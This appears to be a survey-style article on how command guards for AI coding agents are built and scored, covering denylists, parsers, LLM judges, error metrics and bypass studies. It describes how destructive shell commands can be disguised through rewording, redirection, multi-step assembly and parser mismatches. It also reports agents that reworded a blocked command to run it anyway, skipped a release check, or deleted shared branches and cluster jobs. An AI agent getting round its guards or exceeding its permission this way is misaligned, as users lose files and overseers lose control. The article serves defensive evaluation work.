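# Testing AI agents' command guards against disguised destructive shell commands

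## What a command guard does and how it is scored

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to act on a computer. For agents that develop software, the most important tool is the shell, a text interface for tasks such as listing files, installing programs, and copying or deleting data. The agent writes a command, the shell executes it, and the output goes back to the model, which writes the next command. A single command can wipe a folder or a database, and the shell will usually run it without asking for confirmation, so many developers add a command guard. The guard checks each proposed command before it runs and returns one of three verdicts: allow, block, or ask a person.

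The most important commands for a guard to catch are destructive ones, whose effects are serious and hard to undo. Many are easy to spot, but the difficult ones look harmless because of how they are written or because the surrounding request and explanation make them seem safe.

### From request to execution

*AgentWall* (2026), which describes a guard for agents on a user's own machine, gives the example of a developer who asks an agent to clear out old build files. The agent proposes a recursive deletion that is broader than the job requires. Anthropic's reference page on hooks, which are programs that a user can attach to fixed points in a run of its coding agent Claude Code, describes how a guard can check such a command. The agent's proposal is a structured record containing the tool's name and the command as a string. Before anything runs, Claude Code compares the record with two filters,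 one for the tool's name and one for the shape of the command. If both match, it starts the guard program and passes it the record. The program inspects the command and prints a decision. If the program denies the command, the command never reaches the shell, and the model receives the reason as text. If the program prints nothing, the call must still pass the ordinary permission checks.

The shell receives and interprets the string only after the last of these checks, filling in variables and abbreviations. The guard therefore judges the string before the shell determines what the command will do.

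An agent usually keeps trying after a guard blocks a command. In Claude Code's "auto mode", where a language model checks commands, each denial includes an instruction to look for a safer approach, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and escalates to a person. A guard may therefore have to check several differently worded commands with the same aim, even when nobody is trying to deceive it.

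Unlike a command guard, a sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, whatever the command looks like. OpenAI (2026) describes using both when it runs its own coding agent, Codex. The sandbox sets the technical boundary, and requests to cross it go to a human or automated reviewer.

### Why agents need a guard

Some dangerous commands come from bad planning. Anthropic separates overeager behaviour from honest mistakes. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes beyond what the user would approve, while an agent making an honest mistake misjudges how far an action reaches. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and it started deleting branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger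 near-miss. During a long session, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs programs) and queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

Other dangerous commands result from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the web pages, files or tool output that an agent reads. The agent may then try to fetch secrets or change files unrelated to its task. *AgentWall* concedes that a guard at the shell does not prevent the injection, but the guard can still stop the resulting command. Anthropic lists another possible cause, a model pursuing a goal of its own, though it had not seen this in practice when it described auto mode.

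People are bad at checking every command themselves. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and it paid 1,053 testers to see how often they would miss a dangerous command. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic was studying its own product. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so their refusal rate may be too low. Although the commands were plainly dangerous, 116 still got past auto mode, and the study did not measure how many more would have passed if they had been disguised.

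### Four kinds of guard

The simplest guard is a pattern list, which compares the text of a command with patterns written in advance. These patterns form a denylist of commands to block, an allowlist of commands to let through, and often a third list of commands that need a person's approval. Claude Code's permission rules work this way. According to Anthropic's documentation, a deny rule covers the form of a command that the agent usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

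A parser also takes the command text, sometimes with information about file paths, but breaks the text into its grammatical parts before applying any rule. OpenAI's *Rules*, the documentation for Codex's command rules, describes a simple version. When a script is a plain chain of simple commands, Codex splits the chain, checks each command separately and applies the strictest verdict to the whole. When the script contains variables, wildcards or redirections, Codex applies the rules to the entire script as one item. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate guard that undoes some common rewritings, builds a syntax tree, and adds up evidence about the command's structure, meaning, target paths and resemblance to known risky patterns. The guard allows a command if the total is low and denies it if the total is high.

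A trained guard is a language model fine-tuned on labelled examples of agents' actions. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such guard, TS-Guard, whose inputs are the user's request, the session history, the proposed action and, where available, a description of the tools.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that is given a prompt with instructions for assessing actions but has no special training for the task. The designer chooses its input. Claude Code's judge gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, while Codex's gets the planned action and recent context.

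Products combine these approaches. Claude Code applies its pattern rules first and sends whatever they leave undecided, including most shell commands, to the judge. CARE is mainly a parser but consults an LLM judge when the evidence falls in the middle range. A guard's inputs limit what it can get right. CARE receives the command and some path information, but not the user's request or the conversation, so it cannot tell a deletion the user ordered from the same deletion made on the agent's own initiative.

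### Two kinds of disguise

The first way to disguise a command is to rewrite its text. As a harmless example, `ls` lists the files in a folder, and on most Unix-like systems `/bin/ls` runs the same program by giving its location. A pattern that matches only lines beginning with `ls` misses the second spelling. An obfuscated command is a destructive command whose new spelling hides that it is destructive. An agent may write one without ill intent because its training data contained that spelling.

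In the second kind, often called jailbreak-style, the command is unchanged but the text around it is misleading. For example, an agent might propose `echo "tests passed"`, which only prints those words, and describe the step as running the test suite. The command itself shows what it does, but someone who relies on the description will believe that the tests ran. With a destructive command, the agent might claim that the user has already agreed, or that the target is only a temporary copy. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from the judge's input so that a persuasive rationalisation cannot sway the verdict. A false claim in the user's request would still reach the judge, which needs the request to know what the user authorised.

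The defences against these disguises conflict. CARE's narrow input excludes false explanations but leaves it entirely dependent on reading the command correctly. A guard with more context can check whether an action fits the task, but that context can also contain a misleading explanation.

### Counting the errors

A guard can fail by letting a dangerous command through or by stopping a harmless one. Each failure has its own rate:

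- miss rate = dangerous commands let through ÷ all dangerous commands
- false-alarm rate = harmless commands blocked or escalated to a person ÷ all harmless commands

Research papers usually call the second the false-positive rate, and report recall, or the true-positive rate, which is one minus the miss rate. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, and it depends heavily on the mix of commands. Take a test set with 100 dangerous and 900 harmless commands, and three imaginary guards:

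| | Allows everything | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands stopped (of 100) | 0 | 20 | 95 |
| Harmless commands stopped (of 900) | 0 | 9 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 91.1% | 90.5% |
| Miss rate | 100% | 80% | 5% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 59.5% | 92.5% |

Guard A has the highest accuracy of the three guards even though it allows four in five dangerous commands, because 900 of the 1,000 commands are harmless. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving the harmless and dangerous groups equal weight. It is one minus the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, so a guard that allows everything or blocks everything scores 50%.

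Published results are almost as extreme as those in the table. Mou and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard, a guard model for moderating chat, on 1,220 agent steps from AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection. It caught only 6 of the 352 unsafe steps, a recall of 1.70%, but its accuracy was 70.57%. A guard that allowed everything would have scored 71.1%, because 868 of the steps were safe. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model in the same test, caught all 352 unsafe steps but also flagged about 62% of the safe ones, so its accuracy was only 55.74%. Qwen3Guard therefore ranks higher by accuracy, but its balanced accuracy is about 50%, against 69% for GPT-4o.

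Balanced accuracy has a blind spot too. It treats a percentage point of misses as exactly as bad as a percentage point of false alarms, which hardly anyone who runs a production database would accept. It is safer to report the two rates side by side. Together they form the guard's operating point, and a guard can have many of these, since a more cautious threshold or prompt will usually trade misses for false alarms. Auto mode's judge runs in two stages, and Anthropic published figures for both. The fast first stage missed 6.6% of dangerous overeager actions and raised false alarms on 8.5% of real traffic. With the second, more deliberate stage added, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The balanced accuracies come out at roughly 92% and 91%, nearly the same number for guards that would feel very different to use. (The miss rates rest on just 52 actions, so the 17% could plausibly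 be anything from about 9% to 30%.)

A verdict of "ask" on a dangerous command is scored as a catch. This makes guards look more effective than they are, because the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

### Labels, tuning and default settings

All these rates depend on someone knowing which commands are dangerous. A benchmark is a fixed set of examples, each with a label that scorers treat as the right answer. In TS-Bench, which Mou and colleagues built alongside TS-Guard, each agent step has the label safe, controversial or unsafe. Of the 731 steps from AgentHarm, a collection of malicious requests to agents, 210 are unsafe and 315 are controversial. There are 525 dangerous examples if the controversial steps count as unsafe but only 210 if they count as safe, so this choice can change a guard's miss rate even when its verdicts stay the same.

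Tuning a guard on a benchmark means adjusting its training, rules, thresholds or prompt in response to its results on those examples. Its score on the same examples is then a poor guide to how it will do on new ones, so developers usually keep some examples apart for testing. Liu and colleagues set CARE's weights and thresholds on a development set and then froze them. Mou and colleagues trained TS-Guard partly on three domains of Agent Security Bench and tested it on the other seven, as well as on AgentHarm and AgentDojo. Its accuracy was higher than the next-best guard's by 29 points on Agent Security Bench, 12 on AgentDojo and 3 on AgentHarm. The lead was widest on the benchmark it had partly trained on, as one would expect if it had learned some of that benchmark's style, but this isn't proof because the benchmarks also differ in difficulty. Anthropic tuned the first stage of its judge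 on the same set of overeager actions that produced the 6.6% miss rate, so the miss rate on new actions is probably higher.

A guard's default settings are the threshold, rules and prompt it ships with, and they fix one of many possible operating points. If a command matches both an "ask" rule and an "allow" rule, Claude Code prompts the user. Docker's *Permissions*, the documentation for another agent product, puts "allow" first in the evaluation order, so the command runs. Researchers also have to choose settings when they set up a test. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) gave every general-purpose judge the same prompt and cut-off, blocking any action that scored 0.5 or more. On the AgentDojo steps, Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 98% of unsafe actions with 1% false alarms, while Qwen 3.8 27B caught nearly all of them but also blocked 35% of safe actions. Qwen may be the poorer judge,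 or a higher cut-off might have removed much of the difference, but results at one operating point per guard can't show which.

Anyone choosing a guard by its published scores therefore needs to find out whether a guard that does well on ordinary examples still recognises a destructive command when its text, or the story around it, has been made to look harmless. They also need to find out what a comparison of guards at their default settings can show if the benchmark contains few or no disguised commands.

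## Why the text of a command does not settle its effect

The shell rewrites each command in a fixed series of steps before running it, so two commands that look nothing alike can do the same thing. The result also depends partly on the machine, for example on which files are in the current folder, so the same command can do different things in different places.

### From a line of text to a running program

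*Shell Operation*, a page in GNU's manual for Bash, the usual Linux shell, gives the order of these steps. Bash first reads the line and splits it into words and operators. Operators are symbols such as the semicolon, which separates two commands, and `>`, which sends a program's output to a file. Bash then groups the words and operators into commands and performs expansions, which replace parts of the text with other text. Next it carries out any redirections, which connect a program's input or output to a file, and removes them from the list of words. It executes the command only after these steps.

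Expansion changes the text most, and GNU's *Shell Expansions* describes its order. Bash first expands braces, so that `{a,b}` becomes two words. It then fills in home folders, variable values, arithmetic results and the output of other commands. After that it splits the results into words again, replaces wildcards with the names of matching files, and finally removes the quotation marks. Bash determines the program's name only after these expansions. According to the Bash Reference Manual's *Simple Command Expansion*, the first remaining word is the command's name and the rest are its arguments.

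A few harmless lines show what this means for a guard that compares text. Each of them ends with Bash running `echo` with the single argument `hello`:

```
echo hello
echo     hello
echo "hello"
"echo" hello
word=hello; echo $word
```

Bash drops the extra spaces when it splits the line into words. It uses the quotation marks to group characters, then removes them before `echo` starts. In the last line, Bash replaces `$word` with its value, so `echo` receives only the value. A rule that looks for the exact text `echo hello` matches only the first of the five.

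One string can also turn into many commands. `echo *` prints the names of the files in the current folder, so its output differs from folder to folder. In a deletion, the same wildcard determines which files the user loses. Command substitution is harder to check because Bash runs one command and pastes its output into another. In `echo $(date)`, Bash has to run `date` to complete the line. A guard therefore cannot read the finished line without first running the inner command unchecked.

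Redirection can give a harmless program a harmful effect. `echo` only prints, but in `echo hello > note.txt` Bash opens `note.txt` before `echo` starts, and if the file already exists, Bash empties it. `echo` receives only the word `hello`. A rule that allows every `echo` because printing is safe would therefore allow a command that erases a file's contents.

Even the finished command may not be enough to judge by. Git, the system most programmers use to record versions of their files, has commands that discard unrecorded changes. These can destroy a day's work, but do no damage in a folder that has no such changes. Anthropic now provides auto mode's judge with the current state of the repository before a command of this type runs. It also provides whether an upload's destination is public or private, because an upload that is routine when the destination is private can be a leak when it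 is public.

### Ways to hide an effect

Someone who wants a destructive command to look harmless can use any of these steps. The simplest method is to rewrite the text, as in the `echo` examples. *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a July 2025 post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes this happening without an attacker. A user had denylisted a program because the agent kept starting a server with it, but the agent ran the program anyway by writing the command slightly differently. A guard can undo many such rewrites by reducing a command to a plain form before matching, if it reads the line as the shell will.

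Tidying a command's text, such as by removing quotes and spaces, does not help when a different program has the same effect. `printf 'hello\n'` prints the same line as `echo hello`, but the two commands still differ after tidying. The guard, or whoever wrote its rules, has to account for what both programs do.

Ordinary programs can also do things their names do not suggest, such as writing to a file when given the right argument or starting other programs. `time echo hello` runs `echo` and reports how long it took, so a guard that checks only the start of the line checks `time` and misses `echo`. This is also a problem for allowlists, because allowing a program that can start others in effect allows everything it can start. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow rule for the shell by June 2026. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every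 shell command and another 43% had rules with practically the same effect, which allowed interpreters, the programs that run code in languages such as Python. Auto mode ignores rules this broad while it is on.

Finally, an agent can assemble an effect over several steps. It might save the line `echo hello` in a file and later run the file. The first command only writes text, and the second contains only the file's name. A guard that checks each command separately therefore misses their combined effect. Anthropic's prompt for auto mode's judge includes instructions to treat a chain of commands as one action, examine the contents of any file that the agent writes and then runs, and work out what shell command a Python script would assemble. Anthropic has not published a separate miss rate for multi-step cases. The judge also receives the agent's actions without their output, so it can check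 a script that the agent wrote during the session, but not the contents of one that was already on the disk.

### How ShellSieve tests a denylist

In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) used a tool they built, ShellSieve, to measure how often denylists published on GitHub miss a different program or an unusual use of an ordinary one.

Their definitions separate what a rule matches from what a command does. A deny-rule *r* takes a command *c* and its arguments *a* and returns true or false, judging only by how they are written. A denylist *L* is a set of such rules, and it blocks the command if any rule returns true. An operation *o* is a change in the state of the machine, a function from the state before to the state after. Two commands perform the same operation if they leave the same result, however differently they work inside. Chen and Lin then distinguish two situations:

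- *L* fully blocks *o* if it blocks every command on the machine that performs *o*.
- *L* incompletely blocks *o* if it blocks at least one command that performs *o* and misses at least one other.

A missed command is called a bypass. It does not require a software flaw, since the program may be doing exactly what its designers intended. If a list blocks no command that performs *o*, neither label applies, because the list's author presumably did not object to the operation. For example, a list that protects a password file does not fail when it lets an agent read the project's instructions.

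Chen and Lin restricted the study to seven file operations, whose effects are easy to check. They left out network traffic, which would have required imitation servers. They counted moving a file as a copy followed by a deletion. The table shows how ShellSieve recognised each operation and how many more commands a blocklist would need to cover it fully.

| Operation | What ShellSieve checks after the command has run | Commands to add: mean (lowest–highest) |
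|---|---|---|
| Read a file | A token planted in the file appears in the output | 217 (200–222) |
| Write to a file | A given token appears in an existing file | 97 (5–106) |
| Create a file | Something exists at a path that was empty | 98 (63–180) |
| Delete a file | The file is gone | 54 (38–58) |
| Copy a file | The target exists and has the same contents | 39 (27–40) |
| Change permissions | The file has the new permissions | 3 (1–13) |
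| Change owner or group | The file has the new owner and group | 11 (7–12) |

ShellSieve goes through the programs on a standard installation of Debian, a version of Linux. For each program, it gives a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the help text, the manual and any entry in GTFOBins, a community catalogue of standard programs that attackers can misuse. The model proposes arguments that might make the program perform one of the seven operations. The program must do this without other commands chained to it.

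ShellSieve then runs the proposed command in a sandbox containing test files and checks the result. To check a deletion, for example, it creates a file, runs the command and sees whether the file still exists. Chen and Lin preferred this to asking a second model, which might share the first one's mistakes. If the check fails, ShellSieve returns the error messages to the model, which revises its proposal for another test. This continues for up to five rounds, unless the model reports that the program can't perform the operation.

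ShellSieve applies the same procedure to the commands that a denylist names to establish which operations the list blocks. It then compares the two sets of results. Any program that can perform a blocked operation without matching a rule is a bypass. The whole evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model use, which either an attacker or a denylist's author could easily afford.

### What the percentages measure

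Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists, containing 13,332 rules in total, from projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. (Their introduction gives 1,731 lists with the same number of rules, but the abstract, data description and conclusion give 1,709.) Their main finding is that between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed to fully block an operation they were meant to block.

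For each of the seven operations, Chen and Lin took the lists that block at least one way of performing it and counted how many miss another. The rates ranged from 69.0% for one operation to 98.6% for another. Each is a percentage of the lists that block some form of that operation, not of all 1,709. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, attributes the spread to the class of bypass, but the rates vary with the operation.

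A list counts as a failure if it has even one gap, whether it overlooks one obscure program or two hundred common ones. The figures are not miss rates, since a list with one gap might still stop almost all of an agent's dangerous commands. Chen and Lin also did not measure how many harmless commands the lists stop, so their results do not show how any list trades missed dangerous commands against blocked harmless ones.

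Chen and Lin had to infer what each list's author wanted to block from the rules themselves, which probably makes some lists look worse than they are. An interpreter can read, write and delete files, so they treat a list that bans one as an attempt to block all of those operations, though its author may have had something narrower in mind. The Cursor user, for example, banned a program because it kept starting a server, and that rule is not evidence that the user wanted to control every file the program could touch. Chen and Lin acknowledge that they would need interviews to find out what the lists' authors really intended. They argue that people keep their lists short to avoid hindering their own work, and so are unlikely to block more than they mean to. This is plausible for a rule about one file but less so for a ban on a whole interpreter.

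Other features of the study make the problem look smaller. The model is unlikely to have thought of every possible bypass. ShellSieve tested only single commands, so its figures leave out effects assembled over several steps. It also assumed that the guard applies its rules without error, so the figures leave out failures in matching rewritten text. Each bypass that the figures do include performed its operation in the sandbox.

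About 95% of the lists come from small projects with fewer than 100 stars, the marks of approval that GitHub users give, and only eleven come from projects with 1,000 or more. Those eleven had the lowest failure rate on four of the seven operations. This could mean that larger projects write better lists, but in a group this small, a single list changes the rate by at least nine percentage points. The ranking is less informative than Chen and Lin's finding that the failure rate stayed above 44% at every level of popularity and above 46% for each of the three agents.

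### Why lists have gaps and what it costs to close them

The paper's other prominent number, an average of 217 commands that a list would have to add, applies only to reading files. For deletion, which matters most for destructive commands, the average is 54. To close every gap in all the operations it blocks, a list would need 180 more commands on average and 603 in the worst case. The overall average is lower than the average for reading, presumably because many lists do not try to prevent reading. These counts are for one standard installation, and a developer who has added other software will have other programs to consider.

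Adding 54 more names takes little work, especially if a tool like ShellSieve can find them. False alarms are a bigger problem, because most of the missing programs have everyday uses. An agent barred from running all 217 additional programs that can print a file would struggle to do its job. An author can write narrower rules that block only certain arguments, but those rules again depend on how the agent writes the arguments.

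Chen and Lin also tried to find out why authors leave programs off their lists. Part of the reason seems to be that the authors don't know about them. Using Debian's statistics on how many people install each program, Chen and Lin found that less popular programs were generally more likely to be bypasses, but popularity made almost no difference for deletion.

Chen and Lin also propose that authors deliberately leave programs with many uses off their lists so that the agent can keep using them. Programs able to perform several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, against 281 for programs able to perform only one, and Chen and Lin take this as confirmation. This is weak evidence of intent because the count covers all seven operations together. A program that can perform more of them has more chances to get past a list, whatever the list's author intended.

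A similar problem affects their rejection of another explanation, that guard authors overlook programs because the relevant ability is hidden. They compared programs by whether a popular set of short help pages mentions the operation. Of the programs whose page mentioned it, 40.1% were bypasses, compared with 5.7% of the others. But the second group includes every program that can't perform the operation, which would lower its percentage even if many of the rest had hidden abilities. The comparison does show that many bypasses are easy to find in ordinary documentation.

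Professionally maintained lists can also have gaps. Chen and Lin determined by experiment which programs are on a list built into Claude Code's auto mode. They found that it included common interpreters and shells, but not a standard text-processing tool that can start a shell and is present on practically every Unix-like system. They reported this to Anthropic.

That omission matters only to users who have written an allow rule for the omitted program. The list only determines which of the user's allow rules auto mode suspends when it starts, so that commands using the listed programs go to the judge. Commands using an unlisted program go to the judge too, unless the user has written an allow rule for it, in which case they can run without the judge's review. Anthropic's description of the mechanism had already conceded that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

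### Whether an incomplete list is still useful

Chen and Lin assume an attacker who knows every rule on the list and can choose which command the agent proposes. Both assumptions are plausible, since many projects keep their rules in a public repository next to the code, and prompt injection can let an outsider influence an agent's commands. Such an attacker needs only one gap, so it makes sense to count any list with a gap as a failure.

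An agent that deletes the wrong files by accident will usually write the deletion in its most common form, because it isn't trying to get past the guard. A short list that contains this form will stop it, even if dozens of rarer programs could have done the same damage. A list's usefulness against accidents depends on how often agents write dangerous commands in the forms it covers. Chen and Lin did not measure this, and their results don't rule out that a list with many gaps could still stop most accidents.

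This defence of denylists assumes that an agent without bad intentions will not work around a block, but agents sometimes do. One user described a case in the Cursor post but did not know how to reproduce it. Anthropic's incident log contains another, in which a command to release software failed a preliminary check and the agent reran it with an option that skips the check. These cases show that this happens but not how often, so it is hard to say how much it weakens a denylist's protection against accidents.

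A denylist is also rarely the only safeguard. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, has a mode in which shell commands run without asking the user, but according to Anthropic, deny rules still apply in that mode, and attempts to delete the home folder or critical system folders still prompt the user. The rules catch obvious mistakes, and the sandbox limits what other mistakes can reach. GNU's Bash manual gives similar advice about the shell's restricted mode, which disables some of its features. It describes the mode as "only one component of a useful restricted environment" and recommends combining it with allowing only a few verified commands. It adds that containers and similar forms of isolation are more secure.

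Chen and Lin reply that user approval, one of the other layers, barely works. Commands that match no rule usually go to the user for approval, and according to Anthropic's first description of auto mode, users approve 93% of requests. If people approve nearly everything, whatever the denylist misses will probably run, so the denylist has to provide most of the protection.

The 93% is not enough to establish this, because most requests are for routine commands that deserve approval. Anthropic's later experiment is better evidence, because most of the paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of the planted commands early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An agent can easily produce that many prompts in an afternoon. Chen and Lin are right that a gap in the denylist is serious when a tired user is the only check after it.

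Chen and Lin's argument is weaker where a sandbox or an LLM judge backs up the denylist. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode's judge blocked most of the commands that the testers approved. Chen and Lin object that a judge works from the same command text as a denylist and has other weaknesses, including hallucination and inputs designed to fool it. But they did not test a judge, and one can at least recognise a program that is missing from the denylist.

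Some protections work without recognising the command. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes YoloFS, whose designers reviewed 290 public reports of misuse involving 13 agent frameworks. They found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions. YoloFS holds an agent's changes in a staging area and keeps snapshots for correcting mistakes. A deletion can then be undone however the agent wrote the command, though a file system cannot restore records the agent deleted from a database on another machine.

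## Guards that parse the command before the shell runs it

Many coding agents use a parser as their guard. The guard's rules then still work when a line contains extra spaces, quotation marks or a second command, if the guard and the shell split the string the same way.

The command `echo "hello; ls"` only prints text, because the quotation marks turn the semicolon into an ordinary character. Without them, `echo hello; ls` prints a word and then lists the files in the folder. A guard that misread the quotation marks in the first command would find two commands where Bash runs one, and at worst it would ask the user an unnecessary question. Mistaking two commands for one is dangerous, because Bash then runs a command that the guard never checked.

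### Two readings of one string

Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, calls the usual design a parse-then-shell gate. The guard receives a string *s*, parses it into a list of commands and applies its rules to that list. If the verdict is "allow", it hands the original string to the shell, which parses it again from the beginning. The verdict and the effect therefore come from different readings:

- verdict = rules(parse(*s*))
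- effect = what Bash does with *s* on this machine

All eight coding agents that Li studied parse a command before the shell runs it: Roo Code, Cline, Continue, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe and OpenAI's Codex. This design is convenient because the guard only has to parse a command well enough to check it, and Bash does the rest, but it doesn't ensure that the guard and Bash interpret the command the same way.

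Vendors have been fixing the resulting flaws one at a time. Li counted 171 public advisories between July 2025 and October 2026 about ways to bypass an agent's approval of shell commands, 113 of them for OpenClaw alone. *Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German trade-press article, describes five advisories published within four days in October 2026. In each case, the product checked something different from what it then ran. One advisory was for Mistral Vibe, whose developers had already released a fix, but Li tested a later version and found another flaw of the same general kind. Another was for Roo Code, which won't be fixed because its developers have discontinued it.

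### Scoring by observed effect

ParseGap, Li's testing tool, first passes each input string to the vendor's unmodified checker and records the verdict. It then runs the same string through Bash in a container without network access and records which programs start and which files change, both in the project folder and at selected places outside it. It resets the project folder before every run.

An input is *active* if at least one of its observed effects breaks a reference policy. A guard commits a violation if it allows an active input. The miss rate treats active inputs as the dangerous commands, so nobody has to decide from the text alone whether a command is dangerous. This method also excludes strings that look alarming but are inactive. Of 3,000 inputs that ParseGap produced by altering other commands, 315 were inactive, and a guard would otherwise have gained credit for blocking them.

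Observation also has gaps, because a test can count only the changes it is set up to detect. In *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, Jing (2026) tested a different guard by comparing snapshots of a folder before and after each run. The comparison fell short in 3 of 117 runs because the earlier snapshot could not contain an object that the command created. Jing also found that deleting one file from the test folder raised one of the study's scores from 92.0% to 94.0%. Such results depend on the machine's state, which is a good reason to reset it.

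ParseGap also counts more than destructive commands as violations. The read-only policy forbids making any lasting change to a file or starting any program that is not on the allowlist, so creating an empty file counts the same as deleting a project. Reading secret files does not count as a violation. The miss rates below therefore measure how often a checker fails to detect that a command does something forbidden. The same method could often get a deletion past the checker, but the rates do not measure how much damage the test commands did.

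Li assembled 4,174 active cases in six suites:

- 33 demonstrations from published advisories
- 405 combinations of shell grammar
- 968 adversarial templates
- 2,685 altered commands
- 55 cases that use only allowed inspection programs
- 28 cases that change files inside the project folder

Li merged variants that exploit the same decision and found 17 root causes across the eight products. Seven are parsing errors, and five concern arguments, environment variables or redirections. The other five are a fault in how one product combines its rules, two faults in confinement or classification, and two default settings that permit too much when nobody is present to approve commands. Because thousands of cases exercise a small number of flaws, the number of cases a checker misses is a poor measure of how many flaws it has.

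### Parsing, arguments and confinement

Li sorts most violations by where the checker's decision diverges from what happens on the machine. In a parsing failure, the guard splits the input into commands, or a command into words, differently from Bash. Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI both use the open-source parser tree-sitter-bash, in which Li found a defect that hides a second command inside the text of the first. The two companies wrote their deny rules separately, but neither set could stop the hidden command because the parser never passed it to them.

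Qwen Code's first check detected a nested command and returned "ask", but a later step could change that verdict to "allow". Li counts this separately from parsing failures because the guard read the command correctly and then discarded the result. The defects were reported privately to the affected vendors and the parser's maintainers on 22 November 2026, and Li left the exact inputs out of the paper to give them time to fix the problems.

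The second kind of failure can occur even when the guard parses the command correctly. The guard approves a program by its name, but an argument makes the program write a file or start another program. In the suite of 55 cases, every command uses only programs on the allowlist but has an effect the policy forbids. Continue let 9 of them through, Mistral Vibe 20, and the other six checkers between 39 and 47 each. Mistral Vibe let more than a third through even though it has special checks for 15 programs and a check on file paths. Its developers had to anticipate every harmful argument, and the denylists Chen and Lin examined fail because their developers had to do the same for harmful commands.

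The third kind concerns the sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex's sandbox and approval policy as complementary layers, but Li found that when a command matches an allow rule written by the user, Codex runs it outside the sandbox, even in read-only mode. With allow rules for inspection programs in place, 39 of the 55 cases got through. When the same commands ran inside the read-only sandbox without those rules, none left a lasting change.

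According to OpenAI's documentation, the rules "control which commands Codex can run outside the sandbox", and "allow" means running a matching command there without a prompt. Li classes this behavior as a defect and calls it an inversion of policy and sandbox, but the documentation presents it as the purpose of the rules.

Users are likely to approve more than they realize. A rule matches the beginning of a command and allows any arguments after it, and few people know every argument of the programs they use. Someone who allows a program because they think it only displays text also lets its less familiar uses run outside the sandbox. Codex can propose such a rule when it asks for permission, and OpenAI advises users to review the proposal carefully.

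### How the settings change a score

Li ran the checkers under three policy profiles. The read-only profile allows 18 inspection programs, some read-only Git commands, and restricted uses of two other programs. The development profile has a shorter allowlist and adds rules against certain programs. The denylist profile has a broad allowlist and forbids ten programs. The first three columns of figures below show the share of the 968 adversarial templates that each checker allowed under each profile. The last two columns are for the read-only profile, except that Cline's checker ran its standard check on the harmless commands because it had no matching setting for them.

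| Checker | Read-only | Development | Denylist | Inspection-program cases allowed (of 55) | Harmless commands stopped (of 161) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Vibe | 0.9% | 0.6% | 7.4% | 20 | 28 |
| Codex | 2.1% | 1.2% | 7.2% | 39 | 37 |
| Continue | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 9 | 18 |
| Gemini CLI | 4.2% | 3.4% | 22.3% | 41 | 6 |
| OpenCode | 9.3% | 8.5% | 36.4% | 41 | 4 |
| Cline | 42.7% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 44 | 0 |
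| Qwen Code | 43.3% | 42.5% | 87.0% | 47 | 3 |
| Roo Code | 45.9% | 45.0% | 70.4% | 41 | 4 |

Gemini CLI's rate goes from 4.2% to 3.4% to 22.3% without any change to its code. The order of the products changes too. Mistral Vibe has the lowest rate under the read-only profile, but Continue has the lowest under the denylist profile, where Qwen Code replaces Roo Code as the product with the highest. The rates for Continue and Cline are the same under every profile, presumably because their checkers apply built-in rules regardless of the user's lists.

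Li used the read-only policy to determine which cases were active, then used those cases for all three profiles. A command that starts a program outside the denylist breaks the read-only policy, but a user who forbade only the ten programs on the denylist may not object to it. Gemini CLI allowed 22.3% of the cases under the denylist profile, and some of those it allowed may be commands that the profile was never meant to stop.

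The miss rate depends even more on the suite than on the profile. Codex's checker missed 2.1% of the templates but 71% of the inspection-program cases. Pooling all six suites would give it a miss rate of about 4.6%, because the altered commands make up almost two thirds of the total and there are only 55 inspection-program cases. A buyer who saw only the pooled figure would not learn about the checker's serious weakness on inspection programs.

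Some of the difference in miss rates comes from how strict the checkers are overall. The last column shows that the three checkers with the lowest miss rates on the templates under the read-only profile stopped between 11% and 23% of the harmless commands, while the other five stopped less than 4%. Strictness does not explain all of the difference, since Codex stopped twice as many harmless commands as Continue but still let through four times as many of the inspection-program cases.

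### Whether to score the guard or the whole system

When no user rule matches a command, Codex relies on the sandbox and a built-in classifier that labels commands as dangerous or safe. The classifier labeled 954 of the 968 templates (98.6%) as safe. The sandbox, in workspace-write mode, which OpenAI describes as the default low-friction mode, prevented every change outside the project folder. Codex's failure rate on these templates is therefore 98.6% when measured by the classifier's labels, but zero when measured by changes outside the folder.

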